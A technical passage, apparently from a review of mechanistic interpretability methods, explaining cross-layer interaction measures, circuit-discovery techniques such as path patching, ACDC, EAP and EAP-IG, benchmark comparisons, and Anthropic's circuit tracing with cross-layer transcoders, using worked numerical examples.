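(I + M)(I + A)v = v + Av + Mv + MAv

The four terms are the effect that bypasses both attention and the MLP, the effect that passes only through attention, the effect that passes only through the MLP, and the effect that passes through both. To get the same four groups over many layers, one calculates the total effect, then recalculates it with all attention outputs set to zero, with all MLP outputs set to zero, and with both set to zero. Subtracting these results from one another separates the groups exactly, but only within the linear approximation.

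### What layers compute only together

A similar subtraction works on the real, nonlinear layers. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, use it to isolate what a set of layers computes only when all of them are present. For two layers, with i before j, this joint part is

g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

The first term is what layer j adds after layer i has written to the stream, and the second is what it would add without layer i. If the difference is zero, layer j doesn't depend on layer i at this input.

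One can calculate the same quantity from four results: the stream with both layers, minus the stream with only i, minus the stream with only j, plus the stream with neither. For the one-number model at h = 2, that is

5 − 4 − 2 + 2 = 1

This is the contribution that layer j no longer makes when layer i is missing. At h = 1 the joint part is 2 − 2 − 1 + 1 = 0, because layer j adds nothing with or without layer i. Two layers can therefore depend on each other for one input but not for another.

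For a set T of any number of layers, the general form is

U_T(h) = Σ_{S ⊆ T} (−1)^{|T|−|S|} F^S(h)

Here F^S(h) is the stream after running only the layers in S, in their original order, and the vertical bars count layers. The sum covers every subset of T, including the empty one, which leaves h unchanged. For three layers, the formula takes the result for all three, subtracts the results for the three pairs, adds those for the three single layers, and subtracts h. This removes every effect that a smaller group of the layers can produce.

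In this sum, everything cancels except what the last layer of T writes in the different runs. Kim and Lim therefore compare the size of the joint part with the size of what that layer normally writes:

Û_T(h) = ‖U_T(h)‖ / (‖g_last(F^{T∖last}(h))‖ + ε)

T∖last means all the layers of T except the last, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The example gives 1/1 = 1. The ratio can exceed 1, so it isn't a percentage. For instance, a last layer that adds −1 by itself but +1 after the others has a joint part of 2, twice the size of what it writes.

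Kim and Lim applied the method to seven models: five Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, OLMo-1B and Amber-7B. They chose these families because the developers had released versions from different stages of training. They studied every run of two to six adjacent layers, and call the number of layers the order. The joint part, measured relative to what the last layer writes, was larger at the end of training than at the start in every model and at every order. In Pythia-6.9B at order 3, it rose from 0.11 to 0.54. Most of the dependence between layers therefore comes from training rather than from stacking layers.

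To see whether the joint part matters, they subtracted it from the stream just after the last layer of the set and ran the rest of the model. As a control, they subtracted a random vector of the same length at the same place. In both cases they measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts a text, on Wikipedia articles. The table gives perplexity as a multiple of its normal value, first for the joint part and then for the random vector.

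| Model | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Order 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.6 / 3.0 | 809 / 2.0 | 63 / 5.4 | 1,472 / 162 | 1,253 / 898 |
| OLMo-1B | 218 / 18.6 | 2.5 / 1.9 | 4.0 / 2.1 | 3.9 / 3.6 | 19.8 / 7.8 |
| Amber-7B | 2.3 / 1.20 | 1.8 / 1.05 | 1.1 / 1.04 | 2.7 / 1.09 | 1.8 / 1.20 |

Deleting the joint part did more harm than the random deletion in all 35 combinations of model and order, but the size of the difference varied widely. At order 3, deleting the joint part multiplied perplexity by 809 in Pythia-6.9B, compared with 2.0 for the random deletion. In Amber-7B, a model of about the same size, the multiples were 1.8 and 1.05. At order 6 in Pythia-6.9B, even the random deletion multiplied perplexity by 898. Removing a vector that large wrecks the model whatever the vector's direction, so the comparison there is weak evidence about the joint part in particular.

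A random vector is also a weak control because, as Ameisen and colleagues point out about their own experiments, random directions may fall in dimensions the model hardly uses. A stricter control would be another vector that the same layer writes, scaled to the same length. The experiment shows that the joint part isn't noise, but not that it matters more than the rest of what the layer writes.

The method has three further limits:

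- It has been tried only on adjacent layers, while the direct dependencies that Csordás and colleagues found often linked distant ones.
- Most of the runs produce unnatural internal states. At order 6, the joint part combines 32 outputs of the last layer, and in 31 of them at least one earlier layer of the set is missing.
- A set of k layers needs 2^k subset runs. That is 64 for six layers and 1,024 for ten, so the exact method suits short ranges only.

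Kim and Lim's findings are more consistent with those of Csordás and colleagues than they might seem. In Pythia-410M, training concentrated the joint computation in a band of fairly early layers, and in Llama 3.1 70B the earlier layers also had the most influence on later ones.

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) gives a related exact formula for ablations that affect several layers. It has one term for each layer and a remainder for the interaction between layers. The remainder is zero if the ablation affects only one layer. It can be measured separately, but the formula doesn't predict how an interaction in an early layer changes as it passes through the later ones.

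### Similarity between layers as a guide to removal

Running the model without each possible range takes time, so researchers often use a shortcut, most commonly comparing the stream before and after a layer. They use cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors and is 1 when they point the same way. They reason that if a layer barely changes the stream's direction, the model can probably do without it. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) uses this method and classifies late layers with a similarity above 95% as "idle".

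Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, show that judging a layer's importance by how much it turns the residual stream can be badly misleading. Layer 16 of an OLMo model barely changes the stream's direction, but removing it lowered accuracy by 66% on average over ten datasets. The researchers also prove that, however small the change a layer makes, one can construct a transformer that answers every question correctly with that layer and none correctly without it. Later layers amplify the small change, while other layers make large changes in dimensions that don't affect the answer.

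They measured how much each layer changed the direction of the residual stream, and correlated this with the change in accuracy after removing the layer, across 28 middle layers and ten datasets. A correlation of −1 would mean that the change in direction perfectly predicted the loss of accuracy. The correlation was −0.46 for Pythia, −0.23 for Mistral and −0.15 for OLMo.

They propose measuring the loss of accuracy directly, relative to guessing:

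relevance = 1 − max(accuracy without the layer − chance, 0) / max(full accuracy − chance, 0)

If chance accuracy is 25%, and the model scores 75% with the layer and 50% without it, the layer's relevance is 1 − 25/50 = 0.5. A negative value means that the model does better without the layer. By this measure, a layer's importance depended heavily on the task. Removing layer 14 of OLMo reduced accuracy by about 41% on a set of maths problems but by about 1% on a set of coding tasks. Cosine similarity had suggested that the same layers were unimportant on every task.

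Kim and Lim compared a similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, with their own measure as guides to removing two, three or four consecutive layers. Centred kernel alignment measures whether tokens with similar vectors at one layer also have similar vectors at another. In all seven models, pairs of layers with more similar states tended to have a smaller joint part, but neither measure was a safe guide to removing layers.

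In Amber-7B, removing the two-layer block that was rated safest by similarity raised perplexity from 11.0 to 55.7, while removing the block rated riskiest raised it only to 26.9. The joint part ranked Amber's blocks better, but similarity was the better guide for two-layer blocks in four of the five Pythia models. In Pythia-1B, removing the pair with the weakest joint part raised perplexity from 30.4 to 233.1, while removing the pair with the strongest raised it only to 90.6. A layer can contribute a great deal by itself without interacting much with its neighbours, so a weak joint part doesn't mean the layer can be removed safely. Both measures can help researchers choose which ranges to test first, but they still need to remove each range and measure the behaviour under study.

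## Finding the components that carry a behaviour

The search for a circuit starts once the behaviour, the prompts and the measure are fixed. Even GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in it. Wang and colleagues searched this graph largely by hand to find their indirect-object circuit. Later methods automate the search, and most save time by estimating effects instead of measuring them.

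### The circuit found by hand

The circuit's 26 heads fall into seven classes. The table shows what each class does in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class of head | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | first "John" | Copies information about "John" to the next position |
| Duplicate token | second "John" | first "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it first appeared |
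| Induction | second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | final "to" | second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| Negative name mover | final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover | final "to" | varies | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

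Wang and colleagues tested the roles with separate experiments. To see whether name movers copy names in general, they passed the residual stream at each name's position through a head's output-value matrix and then the unembedding. For all three name movers, the same name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

The S-inhibition heads mainly pass on the position of the repeated name. Wang and colleagues patched the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences in which the repeated name had first appeared somewhere else. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using outputs from sentences with a different name in the same position caused less than 8% of that reduction.

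Surprisingly, removing all three name movers lowered the logit difference by only 5%, because eight backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspect that the backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

They reported three scores for the circuit:

- **Faithfulness.** This is the 87% discussed earlier, a shortfall of 0.46 in the logit difference.
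- **Completeness.** If the circuit contains everything the model uses, removing the same heads from both should leave them behaving alike. This held for random sets of heads and for whole classes. But a search for the worst case found sets that left the two 3.09 apart, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference.
- **Minimality.** Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its normal value once a suitable set of other heads was gone.

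A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's logit difference, closer than the full circuit did. But removing random components showed that the smaller circuit was incomplete, so choosing between the two by faithfulness alone would have meant picking the worse explanation.

The circuit also led to a correct prediction. If the model relies on detecting the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause more errors. Adding a sentence about Mary raised the share of prompts on which GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23%, while adding one about John lowered it to 0.4%.

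The account leaves out the MLPs. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of them destroyed the behaviour, and Wang and colleagues didn't investigate why.

### Path patching

Ordinary activation patching can't show whether a head acts on the output directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to measure the effect of one head, the sender, on one chosen receiver:

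1. Run the model on the original prompt and on a version with three unrelated names, and record every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the other version. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, let the MLPs recompute, and record what reaches the receiver.
3. Run the original prompt once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let all later layers recompute. The change in the logit difference is the effect of that path.

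They started with the logits as the receiver and found the three name movers and the two negative name movers. They then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Using the values of those heads as the receiver, they found the duplicate token and induction heads, and using the induction heads' keys, they found the previous token heads.

At each step the researcher has to choose which input of the receiver to patch. Wang and colleagues never traced the name movers' keys, because "Mary" comes so early in the sentence that they expected its key to hold little information about the task. The researcher also has to decide what counts as a direct path. In their analysis a direct path could run through MLPs, so a head still counted as acting directly if an MLP transformed its output. According to *Unboxing the Black Box*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later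 extended path patching to any number of paths at once.

### ACDC: removing edges one at a time

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the backward search. Their algorithm, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and takes the nodes in order from the output back to the input. At each node, it tries every incoming edge in turn by replacing what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. It removes the edge permanently if

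D(G ‖ H without the edge) − D(G ‖ H) < τ

Here G is the whole model, H is what remains of the graph so far, D is the average KL divergence between their outputs over the prompts, and τ is a threshold the researcher sets. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

Each test depends on the removals before it. Suppose that either of two edges could supply the answer alone. ACDC removes whichever it tries first, because the other still supplies the answer, and then has to keep the other. The order of testing therefore determines which edge ends up in the circuit. Conmy and colleagues found one case where the order changed their results. Small losses also add up. A thousand removals could each raise the divergence by 0.0009, which is below a threshold of 0.001, but together raise it by 0.9.

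ACDC was tested on prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a later year. It kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. Earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the manual circuit.

ACDC did less well on other tasks. On the indirect-object task, it never recovered the negative name movers when Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference, and it recovered them only at very low thresholds when they used KL divergence. On two tiny transformers with known algorithms, it performed poorly when activations were replaced with values from corrupted prompts and perfectly when they were replaced with zeros, so a failed search may only mean that the replacement value was wrong for the task.

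### Attribution patching: estimating every edge at once

ACDC runs the model for every edge it tests. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces these runs with an estimate based on gradients. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v)

zᵤ is u's output on the clean prompt, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted prompt, and L is the measure, such as the logit difference. The derivative shows how quickly L changes as v's input changes. Multiplying it by the change in u's output estimates what patching the edge would do. Since v's input is a sum, the same derivative serves for all the edges that lead into v.

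The estimate needs one run on each prompt to get the outputs and one backward pass to get all the derivatives, which together take about as much compute as four runs. Patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of the model, would take 120,000 runs.

Nanda compared the estimates with real patching on the indirect-object task. They were good for the outputs of heads and for queries, keys and values, but poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP. The method assumes that L changes linearly, which is most plausible when the patch is small. He therefore recommends using it to find candidates, then checking the highest-ranked ones with real patching. Missing an important component is worse than flagging an unimportant one, because only flagged components are checked.

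Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to every edge and kept the edges with the largest absolute scores, a method they call edge attribution patching (EAP). Averaged over three tasks, EAP recovered the manual circuits better than ACDC did. But on the one task where they checked the scores, the scores agreed only weakly with real patching (R² = 0.27) and overestimated the effects by about a factor of two. The scores seem to separate important edges from unimportant ones without measuring the effects of either accurately. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP kept gave better results than EAP alone, and Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first, then ACDC.

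### Where the gradient vanishes

Suppose an edge carries the value 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The logit difference equals this value until it reaches a ceiling of 5.5:

m(z) = min(z, 5.5)

Patching the corrupted value into the clean run lowers the logit difference from 5.5 to 0, so the true effect is −5.5. But the derivative at z = 10 is 0, so the estimate is (0 − 10) × 0 = 0, and EAP would discard an edge that the whole answer depends on. Taking the derivative at the corrupted end, where it is 1, gives an estimate of −10, almost twice the true effect.

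Averaging the gradient over several steps, as EAP-IG does, reduces this error. Hanna and colleagues, who introduced the method (IG stands for integrated gradients), define the score as

score(u → v) = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L/∂(input of v), evaluated at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)

Here x and x′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts, m is now the number of steps, and k runs from 1 to m. If the edge's value rises evenly, its values over five steps are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The derivatives are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.4, so the estimate is −10 × 0.4 = −4. With ten steps, the estimate is −5. In a real model the value may rise unevenly, a problem that CEAP, described earlier, tries to correct.

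EAP-IG also works with KL divergence as the measure. On the clean prompt, the model's divergence from itself is zero, its lowest possible value, so every derivative is zero and EAP scores every edge at 0. EAP-IG uses derivatives at points between the clean and corrupted prompts, where they are generally not zero.

On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, though circuits based on exact patching sometimes beat both. Hanna and colleagues found that five integration steps were enough, and that circuits that overlapped similarly with the manual circuit could differ in faithfulness. The second finding weakens the earlier comparisons of EAP and ACDC, which judged a method by how much of the manual circuit it recovered.

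After scoring the edges, the researcher has to decide how many to keep and how to choose them. Keeping the edges with the highest positive scores gives a circuit that performs the task well but leaves out components that work against the answer, such as the negative name movers. Ranking by absolute score keeps these components. Either ranking can select an edge whose sending component has no inputs in the circuit. Hanna and colleagues remove such edges and use a greedy search, which gave more faithful circuits than taking the highest-ranked edges.

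### Learned masks

Both EAP and EAP-IG score edges separately, although a circuit removes thousands of them together. Mask-based methods choose the whole set at once. They give each edge e a number iₑ between 0 and 1 and feed component v a mixture of clean and corrupted values:

input of v = Σₑ [ iₑ zᵤ + (1 − iₑ) z′ᵤ ]

As with the weight masks described earlier, training preserves the behaviour while a penalty keeps the mask small. Rounding the mask's numbers after training gives the circuit. The researcher must set the penalty's strength, which serves the same purpose as ACDC's threshold.

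*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) applied this approach to CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for writing code, using 32 H100 GPUs. The paper notes that estimates like EAP are faster on small datasets, and suggests running EAP first to narrow the search. It also warns that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model produces them, especially when the edges are selected by training the circuit to match those outputs.

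### Token positions and whole paths

Wang and colleagues treated each head at each token position as a separate unit, so their circuit makes up only 1.1% of all head-position pairs. Most automated methods ignore position, so when they keep an edge, they keep it at every token, including tokens where it does nothing for the task.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) scores edges separately at each token position. In a first test on GPT-2 small, using year prompts like those above, its circuits were about as faithful as those of position-blind EAP but had orders of magnitude fewer edges. The fifth token of one prompt may not play the same part as the fifth token of another, so the method needs a schema that divides each prompt into spans whose roles match across prompts. A person or a language model has to write this schema.

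Edges can also be too coarse because many paths from input to output share them. Removing the edge from an S-inhibition head to a name mover affects every path that uses it, whether the signal began in a duplicate token head or an induction head. Isolating Path Effects (IPE), a method by Brunello and colleagues, scores complete paths from the embedding to the logits. It changes only what travels along the chosen path, even where other paths share its edges. This is more precise, but the number of possible paths grows exponentially with depth.

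### How the methods compare

Most of the papers that introduced these methods chose their own tasks and scores. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to compare the methods on the same tasks and scores. The tasks are identifying indirect objects, adding and subtracting two-digit numbers, answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and answering easy and hard sets of school science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

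A method has to supply circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. Plotting faithfulness against size gives a curve, and the benchmark takes two scores from it:

- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. It rewards finding components that help the model choose the right answer.
- The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1, and 0 is best. It rewards matching the model, including the components that work against the right answer.

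Both scores give little weight to small circuits because the area weights each part of the curve by its width. All sizes below 1% of the edges together account for about 1% of the area. A method that recovers nothing until half the edges are included, then improves steadily until all of them are, gets a distance of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. At the low end, the difference between 0.01 and 0.03 could mean that one circuit needs 1% of the edges and another needs 3%.

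*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a later competition on the same benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. The table gives the distance for six of the benchmark's eleven combinations of task and model. The last two rows come from the competition, and a dash means no result.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Indirect object, Qwen 0.5B | Arithmetic, Llama 8B | Colour questions, Qwen 0.5B | Colour questions, Llama 8B | Hard science, Llama 8B |
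|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.36 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG (steps between inputs) | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| EAP-IG (steps between activations) | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.37 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | 0.20 | – | – |
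| Combined scores | 0.03 | 0.02 | – | 0.04 | – | – |
| Stable-sign edge selection | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.45 | – |

Mueller and colleagues name EAP-IG with steps between inputs as the best method on average by both scores. By distance, its lead over plain EAP is small. Across all eleven combinations, the published figures average 0.068 for EAP-IG and 0.075 for EAP, and EAP did better on the colour questions and hard science questions in Llama. EAP-IG's lead is much clearer by the performance ratio, where the averages are 1.56 and 0.93. But a ratio above 1 means that the circuits give the right answer a larger advantage than the whole model does, so it isn't evidence that they reproduce the model's behaviour.

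Exact patching did worse than its own approximation on Qwen. One reason Mueller and colleagues give is that they ran it on fewer prompts because it is so slow. They also suggest a deeper reason, that patching edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many are removed together. Suppose two edges each carry 4 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and the logit difference is their sum up to a ceiling of 4. Patching either edge alone leaves the logit difference at 4, so exact patching scores both at 0. EAP-IG moves the whole input, so both values rise together. Their sum passes the ceiling after two of the five steps, so the gradient averages 0.4 and each edge scores −4 × 0.4 = −1.6. The averaged gradient can therefore give a nonzero score to edges that back each other up, which exact patching misses. But the learned mask also considers edges jointly, and it did worse than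 EAP-IG on the colour questions.

Methods that score whole components did poorly, because keeping a component means keeping all its outgoing edges. Attribution patching of whole components had distances between 0.28 and 0.69.

In the competition, one team averaged the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and a version of Edge Pruning that started from EAP-IG's scores. On indirect objects in GPT-2 small, this raised the performance ratio to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG with steps between inputs. The team submitted results only for the two smallest models. Another team discarded edges whose scores changed sign between samples of the prompts, set a fixed share of positive edges, and chose the rest with an optimisation program. This often matched or beat the best earlier distance, but on the colour questions in Llama its distance was 0.45, worse than plain EAP's 0.09. IPE's distance was 0.02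 on indirect objects in GPT-2 small but 0.57 in Qwen, not far below random. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method clearly wins and that the best one depends on the score. They didn't compare running times.

Neither score shows whether a method has found the right edges, because nobody knows the right edges in a normal language model. So Mueller and colleagues also trained a model to contain a known circuit for indirect objects. They measured how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the rest, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. EAP-IG with steps between activations scored 0.81, EAP 0.73 and EAP-IG with steps between inputs 0.71. Exact patching scored 0.28, which was worse than scoring the edges at random. This is only one artificial model, but the method that was best on average elsewhere wasn't the best at finding the true circuit.

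### The sizes of model reached

Automated searches for component circuits have been run on models with at least 13 billion parameters, the size of the CodeLlama model used with Edge Pruning. The benchmark includes EAP and EAP-IG results for models with up to 8 billion parameters, but Mueller and colleagues could run exact patching only on the two smallest models.

In 2026, an ordinary study can analyse models of 3 or 4 billion parameters. Punzo and colleagues used EAP-IG to search for circuits behind the choice between living and non-living nouns in Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 3 4B and GPT-2 small. A newer variant chooses its steps adaptively, but they rejected it because it is reportedly about five times slower. In Qwen, a circuit with 1.74% of the edges reached 85% faithfulness, while the other three models required between 7% and 13%. Random circuits of the same size scored at least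 85 percentage points lower, so the edges found by the search matter even in models where the circuit wasn't small. Most of the important components were MLPs, spread from the first layer to the late ones.

Circuits of this size are hard to explain. Even the sparsest circuits that Edge Pruning finds in large models can have hundreds of edges, and none of the automated methods identifies what a component does. Conmy and colleagues automated only the search, so researchers still have to run experiments like those Wang and colleagues used to name attention heads by their function.

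## Building circuits from learned features

A circuit of heads and MLPs shows which components matter for a behaviour, but often not what they contribute. A single MLP in GPT-2 small contains 3,072 neurons, and patching the MLP changes all of them at once. Ameisen and colleagues point out that large components also perform many unrelated functions across ordinary text, so an explanation that fits one task may not fit another.

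Researchers at Anthropic developed circuit tracing, a method that replaces a transformer's MLPs with learned features and maps how those features affect one another and the output on a single prompt. They developed it using an 18-layer research model and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024.

### Training a cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps to imitate the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. The activations of the features at layer ℓ are

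a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ x_ℓ)

where x_ℓ is the residual stream and E_ℓ is an encoder matrix with one row per feature. JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. With a threshold of 2, for example, 3.5 stays 3.5 and 1.5 becomes 0.

The imitation of the MLP's output adds up what the features at this layer and all earlier ones write to it:

ŷ_ℓ = Σ_{k ≤ ℓ} D_{k→ℓ} a_k

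The decoder matrix D_{k→ℓ} holds the vectors that layer k's features write to the MLP output at layer ℓ. Training minimises the sum of two losses:

reconstruction loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σ_ℓ Σᵢ tanh(c · ‖D_{ℓ,i}‖ · a_{ℓ,i})

Here y_ℓ is the real MLP output, D_{ℓ,i} is feature i's decoder vectors for all the layers it writes to, joined into one long vector, and the researcher sets λ and c. The tanh function rises steadily at first and levels off at 1. A strongly active feature therefore adds about λ to the penalty however active it is, so the penalty is roughly λ times the number of active features. If the formula left out the decoder's length, training could lower the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate.

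The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Haiku, 30 million features with 235 active per token still left an error of 21.7%.

### From the replacement model to a single prompt

Replacing every MLP with its imitation gives the replacement model. The attention heads work as before, but the features now read a residual stream that other features helped produce, so errors build up from layer to layer.

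Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. They used only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident. This excludes easy tokens, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on ordinary text.

A model that disagrees with the original half the time can't explain a particular answer. For each prompt they therefore build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt, hold its attention patterns and normalisation scales fixed, and add back whatever the features missed at each layer and token position:

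error_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ

The features plus the error now equal the real MLP output, so the local model reproduces every activation and logit exactly. This match is not evidence that the features are right, because it would hold for any features. Suppose an MLP's output is 5, of which the features supply 4.2 and the error 0.8. If a researcher halves the features' activations, the local model keeps the error at 0.8 and gives 2.1 + 0.8 = 2.9. The real MLP might give a very different output, because the true error would have changed too.

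### The attribution graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the errors and the most likely output tokens. The weight of the edge from a feature s to a later feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · Σ_{ℓ_s ≤ ℓ < ℓ_t} u_t · (J_{ℓ→t} d_{s,ℓ})

where ℓ_s and ℓ_t are the layers at which the two features read. The formula works in four steps:

1. Take the vector d_{s,ℓ} that feature s writes at each layer ℓ before t reads.
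2. Carry it forward to t's layer and token position with J, the frozen Jacobian described earlier.
3. Measure how far the result points along u_t, the direction that t's encoder looks for.
4. Add up the results over the layers and multiply by a_s, the activation of s.

An edge represents only the direct effect of one feature on another, through the residual stream and the attention heads' output-value parts. An effect that passes through a third feature appears as a path of two edges.

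Since the nonlinear parts are frozen, the edges into a feature add up exactly to its value before JumpReLU, but the graph is linear only until a feature switches on or off. For example, if a feature has a threshold of 2 and incoming edges of 3.0, 1.0 and −0.5, its activation is 3.5. Removing the first edge leaves 0.5, which is below the threshold, so the activation falls to 0, a drop of 3.5 rather than 3.0.

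### How the model writes "DAG"

The main worked example in *Circuit Tracing* is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the 18-layer model completes with "DAG". The name is fictional, so the model can't have memorised the acronym. The model's tokeniser marks capitals separately, so "DAG" is a single token, and the graph explains that token's logit.

Three features are active on "Digital". Each responds to the word in different spellings or contexts, but only its first letter, D, matters for this prompt, and all three features lead to the same later features. Ameisen and colleagues group such features by hand into supernodes. They tried clustering them automatically, but no method produced all the groupings they needed.

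The simplified graph has three main paths. Features for "Digital" lead to features promoting D as the first letter of the completion, features for "Analytics" lead to features promoting A as the second, and features for "Group" lead to features promoting G as the third. The letter features then feed a set of features that promote "DAG". Other features represent being inside an acronym, or inside one that starts with N. The features for each word also have direct edges to the output.

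"National" has almost no influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the method doesn't explain.

### Pruning the graph

Even a short prompt can give a graph with millions of edges. To find the important ones, the pruning algorithm first replaces each edge weight with its absolute value and rescales the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Put A for the resulting matrix. The influence of every node on every other, over paths of any length, is then

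B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose the output gets 0.6 of its input from feature X and 0.4 from feature Y. Y gets 0.75 of its input from X and 0.25 from an error node, and X gets all of its input from a token embedding. X's influence on the output is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.9. The embedding also has an influence of 0.9, Y has 0.4, and the error node has 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1.

The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones, up to 80% of the total. In the example, the total is 2.3, so it keeps X and the embedding, which together account for 78%. It then prunes the remaining edges similarly, keeping about 98% of their influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 edges.

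Because the algorithm takes absolute values, it treats two edges of +5 and −5 into the same feature as important, even though they cancel out.

The share of nodes to keep is a judgement about readability. For another acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give these results, where completeness measures how much of the important nodes' input the graph accounts for:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
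|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Their published diagrams are even simpler because they leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as those that recognise a maths problem. The researchers chose not to measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams explain.

### Changing a feature across several layers

A graph describes the local replacement model, so the researcher has to test the graph by changing features in the original model. This is awkward with cross-layer features, because each one writes to many layers.

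The obvious way to remove a feature, subtracting its contribution at each layer while the model runs, counts part of its effect twice. Suppose a feature contributes 2 to the MLP output at layer 2 and 1 at layer 3. In the original model, the layer 3 MLP adds half of whatever the layer 2 MLP added. Removing the feature should lower the residual stream by 2 + 1 = 3. But after 2 is subtracted at layer 2, the layer 3 MLP recomputes its output and already adds 1 less. Subtracting another 1 there makes the total drop 4.

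Constrained patching avoids this by calculating all the altered MLP outputs in advance, from the values recorded in the normal run, and holding the MLPs at those values up to a chosen end layer. In the example, layer 2's output is 2 lower and layer 3's is 1 lower, which gives the correct total reduction of 3. After the end layer, the model's own MLPs respond to the altered stream. The attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

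Holding the MLPs fixed also blocks indirect effects inside the range. If the altered feature normally activates a second feature at layer 3, and the range ends at layer 5, the second feature's contribution to layers 3 to 5 doesn't change. Extending the range to the last layer would fix every MLP output, so the experiment couldn't test how the model responds.

The "Analytics" features show why the end layer matters. They act mostly through features in layers 13 and beyond that promote an A, "DA" or "DAG". The effect of suppressing the "Analytics" features should therefore level off as the end layer approaches 13, then shrink as the range begins to cover those later features.

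Iterative patching lets a change to one feature affect later features. After each change, the researcher recomputes the features that read from the altered layers, passes their new values on, and returns the resulting stream to the original model at the end of the range. This captures more of the feature's effect, but only as the transcoder represents it, and errors build up with every round of encoding and decoding. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a particular edge because fewer things change at once.

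In the acronym example, the intervention set every feature in a supernode to the negative of its normal value. Suppressing the features for a word suppressed the features for its initial, and suppressing either "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened the features promoting "DA". Suppressing the A supernode had little effect on the output at this strength but did have an effect at five times the strength. The A supernode contained one feature, while the D supernode contained six.

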